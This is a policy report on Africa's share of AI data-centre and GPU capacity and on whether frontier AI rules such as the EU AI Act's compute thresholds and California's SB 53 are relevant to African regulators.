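# Scarce AI computing power in Africa and the view that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant there

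## What frontier AI rules are, and why they can seem beside the point in Africa

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and official guidance that place duties on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known examples are in the European Union, California and New York. Africa has 18% of the world's people but, by the MIT Kuo Sharper Center's count, less than 2% of its data-centre capacity, and no company there trains a model of this kind. Rules for the makers of such models can therefore seem irrelevant there. This report uses "the irrelevance argument" to mean the reasoning that African regulators can ignore frontier rules because the continent is short of computing hardware.

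### Compute, models and roles

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer exposes the model to data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone types a question into a chatbot. Training is extremely expensive, but a developer pays for it once per model. Each inference costs very little, but a popular model performs a great many of them.

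Both activities use compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw images on screens but also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The size of a training run, which is what matters in law, is the total number of FLOP it uses.

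Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU now some years old, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. A run of that size would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year. This only indicates the scale, because newer chips are faster and no real training run keeps its chips at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

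A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, but researchers define the category differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines these models mainly by size, as those trained with the most compute so far, and adds that they may threaten national security. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines them by danger, as highly capable foundation models (large models on which other products are built) whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for any AI that breaks new technological ground. The three definitions probably cover much the same few models today. But defining them by size draws attention to where the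 chips are, while defining them by danger leaves open where the harm might occur.

Many frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters on servers it controls and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

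AI law assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions used in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A provider, or developer, is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi analysis of a Kenyan bill, gives the example of a Kenyan bank that decides on loans with a credit-scoring system built on a foreign company's language model. The foreign company is the model's developer and the bank is the deployer. A student in Mombasa who asks a chatbot to explain a chemistry problem is only a user, not a developer or deployer.

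Real products can involve longer chains. Latif imagines a patient in Nairobi using a Kenyan hospital's diagnostic tool on a phone. The tool's model was first trained on servers in the United States, then trained further in Ireland, and it reaches a Kenyan technology company through a cloud provider incorporated in the Netherlands. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that such chains matter to regulators because the company that trains a model, the company that serves it to customers and the person who uses it are generally different. The European term "provider" covers the makers of finished systems as well as the makers of models. A Nairobi start-up that builds a farming advice tool on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand would therefore be the provider of a system without having trained a frontier model, but frontier rules concern the provider of the underlying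 model.

### What frontier rules are for

These rules address large-scale harms. Ireri and colleagues class an AI risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. The leading developers' safety policies, which the same researchers survey, concentrate on cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. According to Belfield, until recently a government learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it, unless the company had chosen to give notice. Officials then judged the danger from harm that had already happened or from speculation. Frontier rules are meant to bring that judgement earlier, when the developer can still change the model or hold it back.

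The rules require a developer to work out how its model might cause large-scale harm and to test it for the abilities that would make such harm possible. Ireri and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do, tests of what it tends to do when it has a choice, and tests of whether safety measures still hold when the model works against them. Developers must also protect the model's parameters from theft, since anyone who copies them has the whole model, and report serious incidents to an authority. Some places also require them to publish their safety procedures. The combination of requirements varies by jurisdiction. Heim and Koessler find notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity in the EU's Act, while California's law, as Ireri and colleagues describe it, relies on a published safety framework and New York's on a detailed testing protocol. Belfield's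 2024 list of requirements also includes the reporting of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, so it covers the owners of hardware as well as the developers of models.

Lawmakers then need a way to decide who must comply, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as the standard way to do this in nearly every field of policy. Ideally a threshold would measure danger directly, but people often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Belfield presents training compute as the substitute that governments have settled on. Heim and Koessler note that more compute generally goes with greater capability, that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and that a data-centre company can verify it without learning trade secrets. They add that a high threshold spares small firms, because compute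 costs money. They also concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some very large models may be fairly harmless and some small ones dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and base the safeguards on that examination. On Belfield's assumptions, frontier governance can concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies in the world.

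Much of AI law works without such a filter. Heim and Koessler argue that most requirements in a complete legal framework should not depend on training compute. *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026) shows that several African states already regulate AI through data protection statutes, limits on automated decisions and conditions in public procurement. The irrelevance argument doesn't apply to these rules, so a person can accept it and still want strict rules for a bank's credit-scoring software.

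### The irrelevance argument, step by step

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Africa has almost no frontier-scale compute.
2. So nobody there trains frontier models.
3. Frontier rules bind those who train such models.
4. So the rules would bind nobody in Africa.
5. So African regulators need not bother with them.

Steps 1 and 2 can be checked by counting chips and data centres, and by listing the companies that have trained frontier models and where they did it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, place the development of advanced models mainly in the Global North and China. Sidney attributes the American and Chinese lead to concentrated compute, along with capital, cloud infrastructure and platforms. The word "so" in step 2 adds a causal claim, that a shortage of local hardware keeps African companies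 from training frontier models. This claim needs separate evidence, because a company can in principle rent chips on another continent.

Step 3 is an interpretation of law. Ansari compares the EU AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order and the emerging British code, and finds that each uses training compute to determine when duties apply and none attaches a duty to inference. Whether a given frontier law can bind anyone besides the developer depends on its wording. Step 4 is also a legal interpretation, though its geographical premise comes from step 2. "Nobody in Africa" could mean no company established in Africa or no company whose products Africans use, and a law can be drafted to reach either group. The argument needs the first meaning to get from step 2 to step 4.

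The last step is a policy judgement that does not follow from the first four steps alone. It also depends on the premise, seldom stated, that a regulator should concern itself only with rules that bind someone on its own territory. Someone could accept every measurement and legal reading in the first four steps and still reject that premise. A person who thinks step 4 is mistaken could still reach the same judgement on grounds of cost.

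### A view more often implied than stated

No African minister or regulator seems to have argued all five steps in public. The evidence that the view has influence is mostly that officials say little about frontier risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union's own. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development, while the two researchers rated six of the thirteen national documents low on safety. When officials discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. The risks of increasingly capable frontier systems received little attention, and Morocco went furthest in raising them. Segun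 and colleagues report a similar gap in government action, with only 26.8% of the African states measured showing any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

This silence is weak evidence of what officials believe. The collection of speeches is small, and Iluobe and Selvan had to leave out some material for lack of translations. They also offer explanations unrelated to who trains frontier models. A government short of money for clinics and power lines may put off spending on AI safety. Officials may also focus on disinformation and privacy breaches because these have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators. A minister could neglect frontier rules for either reason without thinking them irrelevant.

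People outside Africa make this assumption too. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) found it in international research on catastrophic AI risk, which focused overwhelmingly on the United States, China and Europe. They wrote that many observers had assumed there was "little to no role" for countries of the global south in governing advanced AI because those countries seem peripheral to building it. They argued against this assumption.

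Within Africa's own debate, *Rethinking AI Regulations in Africa Part 1* (2024) comes closest to arguing explicitly that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant there. The study, covered in TechCabal's *AI Regulation is premature for Africa, says new study by Qubit Hub*, calls recent regulation timely for the "AI powerhouses" but premature in Africa, where data, infrastructure, talent and markets are all limited. It objects to AI regulation in general, so it goes further than the irrelevance argument.

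Two other positions are easy to mistake for it. The first is that regulation would be too burdensome. An opinion piece on the Kenyan bill, The Standard's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, warns that a university student writing code with AI could get caught in "regulations designed for billion-dollar tech companies". This objection, that imported rules would bind too many Kenyans, is close to the opposite of step 4. The second is that international safety work has the wrong priorities. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks, which arise from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise from the institutions that use it, and argues that international safety work neglects deployment risks. Orembo calls concerns about frontier models legitimate and wants African institutions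 to be able to test imported frontier systems themselves, though readers might mistake the piece for official indifference to frontier AI because Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

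## How much AI computing power Africa has, and why so little

The irrelevance argument begins with two factual claims, that Africa lacks compute and that it lacks frontier developers. People who repeat them usually cite a single percentage, but some of these percentages count electrical capacity, others AI chips, and others people who can get time on a chip.

### Four measures of the shortage

Operators measure a data centre's capacity in megawatts (MW), the electrical power available to its computers. The Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, counted 360 MW of active capacity in its 2026 economic report, with another 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics told a webinar that the continent has more, 500 to 600 MW of live capacity,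 as Okonji reports in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*.

The gap probably comes from data center space that is ready but empty. Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) describes the ADCA's 360 MW as active IT load, which suggests power that computers already draw. Zibi spoke of capacity, which would include powered halls without customers yet. The ADCA's chair, Faith Waithaka, expects construction in Africa to run ahead of use, so capacity ought to exceed load.

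The ADCA puts Africa's share of world capacity at 0.6%, which implies a world total of about 60 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts). Mzekandaba instead sets the 360 MW beside a "global" active capacity of 5.5 GW, which would make Africa's share 6.5%. But 5.5 GW cannot be a world total, since the developers of a single campus in Abu Dhabi plan 5 GW there, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026). The figure presumably covers one region or one class of facility. Against 60 GW, Zibi's 500 to 600 MW would be 0.8% to 1%. His estimate and the ADCA's both fit the usual summary of "less than 1%", and the MIT centre's "less than 2%" is a looser version of the same finding.

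If operators finish everything they have started or planned, African capacity will reach about 1.2 GW by 2030, more than three times today's figure. The ADCA still expects Africa's share of global capacity to stay near 0.6%, because the rest of the world is building just as fast.

A data centre's capacity in megawatts is a poor measure of its AI computing power, since most data centres are full of ordinary servers that store files, run websites and process payments. Zibi estimates that Africa hosts roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute and accounts for 0.3% of its public cloud use. Okonji's account gives no method for either figure, so they are best treated as one analyst's judgement. Still, Africa's share of AI compute is probably no higher than its share of cloud use, because AI chips are so new to the continent.

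The most quoted figure is that only 5% of Africa's "AI talent" has the compute it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme's website. The figure is based on an analysis of compute use among 11,000 members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists that Lee founded. One percent had GPUs in their own offices, and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, typically with donated credits or venture capital. The other 95% worked on laptops without GPUs or used Google Colab, a free service that limits how long and how heavily people can use its chips. Tsado and Lee estimate that a start-up in a rich country can revise a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African competitor may wait up to six days.

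This is good evidence about Zindi's members but weaker evidence about Africa as a whole. Many of the members may be students who would not have a GPU budget anywhere, and both founders were campaigning for donors to buy GPUs for Africa. Their prices also look high. They say most of the 4% can afford about $1,000 a month, which buys two hours a day on an A100, or nearly $17 an hour. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of African computing, found the newer H100 renting for a little over $2 an hour on reserved terms in September 2025. Either rents have fallen steeply or Tsado and Lee were pricing a server with several chips. The access figure has also changed in retelling. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports that 5% of African *businesses* say they have the affordable AI they need, which is a different claim.

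Even at a more generous price, the Zindi figure reflects a shortage of computing power at a scale far below frontier AI. It concerns people who struggle to adapt small models, so a regulator can learn little from it about whether anyone nearby might train a very large one.

### Where the chips are

Africa's data centres are concentrated in a few countries. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) counts about 256 on the continent, based on industry listings, fewer than half as many as in Germany or the United Kingdom. South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28, Kenya 19, Morocco 14 and Egypt 13, together more than half of the total. South Africa's lead is larger than these counts suggest, because its data centres are bigger. Baker McKenzie reports that the country's largest operator alone runs close to 190 MW, more than half of the ADCA's total for the continent.

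*Compute North vs. Compute South* maps where AI chips are, as opposed to data centres. Cloud companies sell computing by "region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and a customer who wants GPUs has to choose a region that offers them. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at Oxford and the Australian National University, recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in every region of six big cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They then interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy bodies and research to check and explain the pattern.

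They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. They sorted the world into three groups according to the best chip on offer:

- The "Compute North" is the 17 countries, among them the United States and China, with the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023. These chips suit training.
- The "Compute South" is 13 countries that had nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which is slow for training but adequate for inference.
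- The "Compute Desert" is every other country, with no GPUs to rent from these companies at all.

South Africa was the only African country with any cloud regions. One of its three regions offered GPUs, and those were V100s. That placed South Africa in the Compute South and the rest of Africa in the Compute Desert. Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that the location of hardware affects how governments can regulate AI, because their legal power is strongest over hardware inside their borders. A Compute North country can therefore set conditions before a training run starts. South Africa could use its data centres to control which systems run locally but has little influence over how developers build them, and a country in the Compute Desert has neither form of control.

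The census recorded which types of chip each region offered, but not how many. It left out private clusters and chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The interviewees thought that counting chips would show a wider gap, since American regions probably held more of every type.

Later counts suggest the pattern has lasted. The same team extended its method to nine companies and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, as The Decoder reports in *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method for its own statistics. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the nine companies receive more than 70% of the world's public cloud spending. In November 2026, Newzroom dot Africa's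 *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* rechecked the public listings. Google listed no TPU zone in Africa, and Amazon's and Microsoft's African regions were all in South Africa. Agbeyangi and Lukose write that Microsoft has extended its cloud to Lagos, but they may mean a smaller installation, because Microsoft does not list Lagos as a region.

Universities and governments own some computers too. Manouan and colleagues put the total at up to 35 supercomputers across 11 African countries. Most of these machines rely on ordinary processors and do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. The researchers used manufacturers' reports, academic papers and government records to build the Africa Compute Tracker, a public map of machines faster than 0.2 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second). The notable systems with GPUs are small and mostly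 old.

| Country | System | Speed in petaFLOPS | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | One Nvidia DGX A100 server (2020) | 5.0 | 8 A100 |
| Morocco | Toubkal | 3.15 at first, perhaps 60 after upgrades | about 20 A100 and 12 H100 |
| South Africa | Lengau (2016) | 1.03 | 36 V100 |
| Senegal | Taouey (2019) | 0.54 | 48 V100 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Unnamed (2018) | 0.32 | 24 K80 |
| *For comparison* | *One Nvidia DGX B300 server (2025)* | *72 to 144* | *8 B300* |

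These five African systems have about 150 GPUs in total, compared with 24,000 in JUPITER, a publicly funded European supercomputer. The speeds in the table are not strictly comparable, because engineers usually rate supercomputers on high-precision arithmetic and AI servers on the lower-precision arithmetic that AI tolerates. Still, a single new server would be much faster at AI work than most of the African machines. The machines' age is also a problem because some of the software techniques that make large models efficient depend on features that Nvidia introduced with the A100 or later. Older chips run these techniques slowly or not at all.

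### Chips installed and chips announced

The largest confirmed group of AI chips in Africa belongs to Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Its Cape Town "AI factory", a data centre built around AI chips, has more than 2,000 GPUs, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026). That is over ten times as many as the five public systems in the table. The Oxford census covers only the giant cloud companies, so it omits this site and now understates what a South African customer can rent. In September 2026 Cassava and Vodafone Egypt opened a second site, which rents Nvidia chips to Egyptian government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*), so Egypt, at least, no longer belongs in the Desert.

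Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, told a conference in Cape Town that running 40,000 GPUs would take more than 100 MW, according to *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026). That is about 2.5 kilowatts per chip, presumably including its share of cooling and networking. At this rate, the Cape Town chips need around 5 MW. The ADCA's 360 MW of active capacity could run roughly 144,000 GPUs, but only if banks, telephone companies and government offices removed all their servers.

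The largest single campus in Stargate, an American programme of AI data centres, is rated at 1.2 GW, according to Baker McKenzie. At Chislett's rate it could run about 480,000 GPUs, or 240 times the number in Cape Town. Its rating also matches the capacity forecasters expect all of Africa to have, for all purposes, in 2030. Chislett called 40,000 GPUs "a very small component" of what the United States has. A developer that rented the whole Cape Town site for long enough might still pass the lowest legal compute thresholds, but the site serves many customers at once. Part of its work is inference on other companies' models. *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*, an October 2026 press release from Cassava Technologies, describes a locally hosted service that runs Nvidia's Nemotron models.

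Announced projects would give Africa much more computing power. Cassava plans to install 12,000 GPUs at five sites. Ziaad Suleman, its chief executive for South Africa and Botswana, calls its target of 40,000 by 2030 an aspiration that depends on customers. The company has space for a 20 MW installation in Johannesburg, enough for about 8,000 GPUs. In August 2026, three other companies announced that they would install more than 400 Nvidia B300 chips in South Africa (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). Manouan and colleagues describe a 100 MW project beside a hydroelectric dam in Uganda. The project's backers planned to open the first phase in the second half of 2026.

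The biggest planned project by far is a 500 MW AI factory near Casablanca. Whitehead (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* that Nvidia has confirmed the location. The factory would exceed all the active capacity the ADCA counts in Africa, and at Chislett's rate it could hold about 200,000 GPUs. If it is built at that size, step 1 of the argument will be false for Morocco.

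The suspension of an earlier flagship project is a reason for doubt. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced they would invest more than $1 billion in Kenya. G42 and its partners were to build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria to support a new East African region of Microsoft's cloud, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), which links the project's troubles to power supply, policy direction and public interest. By August 2026 the partners had suspended the project, which Africa Confidential took as a sign that such ambitions far exceed what African grids can supply. When Microsoft appointed a new head for East Africa the following month, Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project. A Greek firm's proposed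 $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa, which would not use the national grid, is also still only a plan, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*.

Forecasters seem to expect developers to drop or delay much of what they have announced. Baker McKenzie notes that recent South African plans alone could take that country's load past 1.2 GW, but the same article gives 1.2 GW as the 2030 forecast for the whole continent.

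### Why there is so little

Most explanations start with electricity. According to Baker McKenzie, a conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW and a new AI facility 100 MW or more. The supply has to be steady day and night. Agbeyangi and Lukose describe fairly stable grids in North Africa, South Africa and Kenya, but daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa. Even with Kenya's fairly stable grid, the Olkaria project ran short of power. South Africa has a history of scheduled power cuts, and operators there now finance solar farms, batteries and backup generators along with their buildings. Each of these adds to the cost of an African site.

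But power is scarce nearly everywhere that companies want to build. Companies building large sites in established markets wait three to five years for a supply contract. In October 2026 Microsoft abandoned plans to move into the United Kingdom's largest data centre because of concerns about its power supply (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). American companies respond by paying for their own power stations. A shortage of electricity can therefore explain why building in Africa is slow and expensive, but it can't by itself explain why Africa's share is only 0.6%. Whether companies can pay to get round the shortage matters at least as much.

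That ability depends on capital. Cassava's 12,000 GPUs cost an estimated $720 million, or $60,000 per chip including everything around it, so 40,000 would cost about $2.4 billion. The company is reportedly trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for chips, from investors in the Middle East and the United States. This comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, relayed by Popa (2026) in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. The five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, much of it from their own profits, whereas an African operator has to borrow or sell shares, and on worse terms. Baker McKenzie, citing the ADCA and the World Economic Forum, writes that lenders charge African borrowers more than the continent's record of defaults justifies. Weak grids also raise the cost of capital, because lenders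 to data centres worry that a grid operator will cut a project's power supply.

Chips and cloud services are priced in dollars. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile-phone industry's trade association GSMA, finds that computing costs roughly the same everywhere in absolute terms but far more relative to incomes in Africa. When the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi falls, a start-up's cloud bill rises while its customers still pay in local currency. Some people cannot pay at all, because cloud companies generally want an international bank card and few accept the mobile money that most people use. Only about 4% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. These obstacles affect students and small firms most. They would hardly stop a company with tens of millions of dollars, so they explain the Zindi figure better than they explain the lack of frontier training.

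Weak demand is harder to assess because it is both a cause and a result of the shortage. A GPU loses value quickly and has to be in use most of the time to repay its cost, so operators build where they already have customers. Zibi told the webinar that the big cloud companies enter a market only after demand there has matured. He thinks governments could get demand started by moving their own records and payment systems onto local servers. *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* (2026), an investor guide based on the ADCA's report, warns against speculative overbuilding.

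Known demand for training looks small by frontier standards. Manouan and colleagues cite a UN-led coalition that documented a need for 7 million GPU-hours of model training in Africa. They do not say over what period, but the 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town could supply that much in about five months. By their account, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s for roughly three months, which would have taken about 35 million GPU-hours. Real demand in Africa may be larger than 7 million hours, because that figure reflects what people asked for in a market where few could pay. Cassava's sites also filled up sooner than the company expected.

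AI training does not need to happen near the developer, so a developer in Nairobi or Paris can use an American data centre and lose little by it. An interviewee told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that cloud companies prefer to gather their strongest chips in a few places because so few customers do advanced AI development. Distance matters more for inference, because a voice assistant becomes irritating if its answers arrive late. A signal from Africa to the nearest Amazon or Microsoft cloud region and back typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. This delay gives companies some reason to put inference chips in Africa, but no comparable reason to put training clusters there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues leave open how long the concentration will last. Africa will catch up in time if new chips merely reach distant markets late, but it may not if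 large clusters keep attracting customers and more chips.

American export rules probably explain less of Africa's shortage than their critics suppose. Nvidia had about 94% of the market for AI chips in early 2025, so the United States could in principle decide what reaches Africa. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and would have restricted exports to most of them, including those in Africa. Manouan and colleagues treat these tiers as a serious barrier, but the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. Earlier controls, from 2022, mainly targeted China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had already pointed out that those controls could not explain why so many other countries, free to buy the best chips, had mostly old ones. Since then Cassava has filled a hall in Cape Town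 with Nvidia chips, and other South African companies have announced an order for Nvidia's B300, a 2025 model. The accounts of Cassava's expansion mention money, power and customers as constraints, but not export licences.

### Who develops AI in Africa

No frontier developer is based in Africa. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or British, and their strongest competitors are Chinese. African organisations also build models, but not frontier ones. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained a language model called InkubaLM from scratch. Sunbird AI in Uganda adapts open models to local languages, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. In Senegal, a volunteer community called GalsenAI built software that speaks Wolof, using chips borrowed from a start-up. Manouan and colleagues consider even a model like InkubaLM out of reach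 for many African specialists and recommend adapting existing open models instead.

The foreign companies mostly keep infrastructure, sales and training in Africa. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Huawei and IBM have data centres in South Africa, mainly for local businesses. Google DeepMind supports a master's course at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which has centres in five countries. As Whitehead notes, Microsoft's new head for East Africa comes from government relations and public policy, which suggests that the company considers this experience important for the job. According to Newzroom dot Africa, these companies keep their largest groups of GPUs outside Africa.

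The facts in steps 1 and 2 are therefore correct for now, but it is less certain that the first leads to the second. If training jobs can run abroad, a company in Lagos could rent a cluster elsewhere, provided it had the money. For Llama 3, the rent alone would have come to more than $60 million by Manouan and colleagues' estimate. A member of Zindi's better-off 4%, spending $1,000 a month, would take 5,000 years to spend that much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put the cost of the official training run of its V3 model at only $5.6 million, but this excludes the hardware, the failed experiments and the earlier research. A developer also needs experienced researchers, and many of Africa's leave for the United States, Britain or Canada. The lack of chips and the lack of developers look more like two effects of scarce capital than like a cause and its effect.

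Africa could gain frontier AI developers and the chips to train frontier models separately, and either could weaken the argument that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant there. A well-funded African company could train a frontier model in Texas without any new GPUs being installed in Africa. If the Casablanca site opens, a foreign developer could rent it and train a frontier model there without involving an African developer.

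## Which developers the compute thresholds catch

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea each have a law that uses training compute to identify the most capable AI models and places duties on their developers. Step 3 of the irrelevance argument is therefore broadly correct about these laws. According to step 4, similar rules would bind nobody in Africa. Whether that is true depends on another part of each law, which sets the connection a developer must have with a place before that place can regulate it.

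### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers typically need about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Lelapa AI's InkubaLM has fewer than half as many parameters, so it is probably well below the threshold. The threshold comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts, and the Commission can depart from it for unusually versatile or narrow models.

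Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Providers of upper-tier models have to test them, including with deliberate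 attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these providers.

The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to *Article 2*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the amended text. Neither compute threshold determines which companies the EU may regulate. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model through an online interface, as a download, through a cloud service or inside an application.

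The EU's upper-tier duties apply to a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and sells or releases it in the EU, wherever the chips are. A company that trains such a model in Texas and sells access to it in France has all of these duties, and it would have the same ones if it had trained the model in Casablanca. If it had trained the model in Paris but offered it only to customers in Nairobi, it would probably have none of them, because it would not have put the model on the EU market.

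A company outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Commission can then send its questions to that representative.

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, as planned, although an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first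 requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could even recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Providers whose models were already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, about safety incidents. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, so the upper threshold already applies largely to imported models.

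### California, New York and South Korea

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other major modification by the developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

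Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have further duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers. A new African company that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations before it had much revenue would therefore have only the lighter duties and face no fine under SB 53 for neglecting them.

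SB 53 has no clause on territorial scope. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) suggests that the law may apply outside the state. This has mattered little so far because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. A court would probably require some link with the state before upholding a fine on a foreign company, and selling access to Californians might well be enough.

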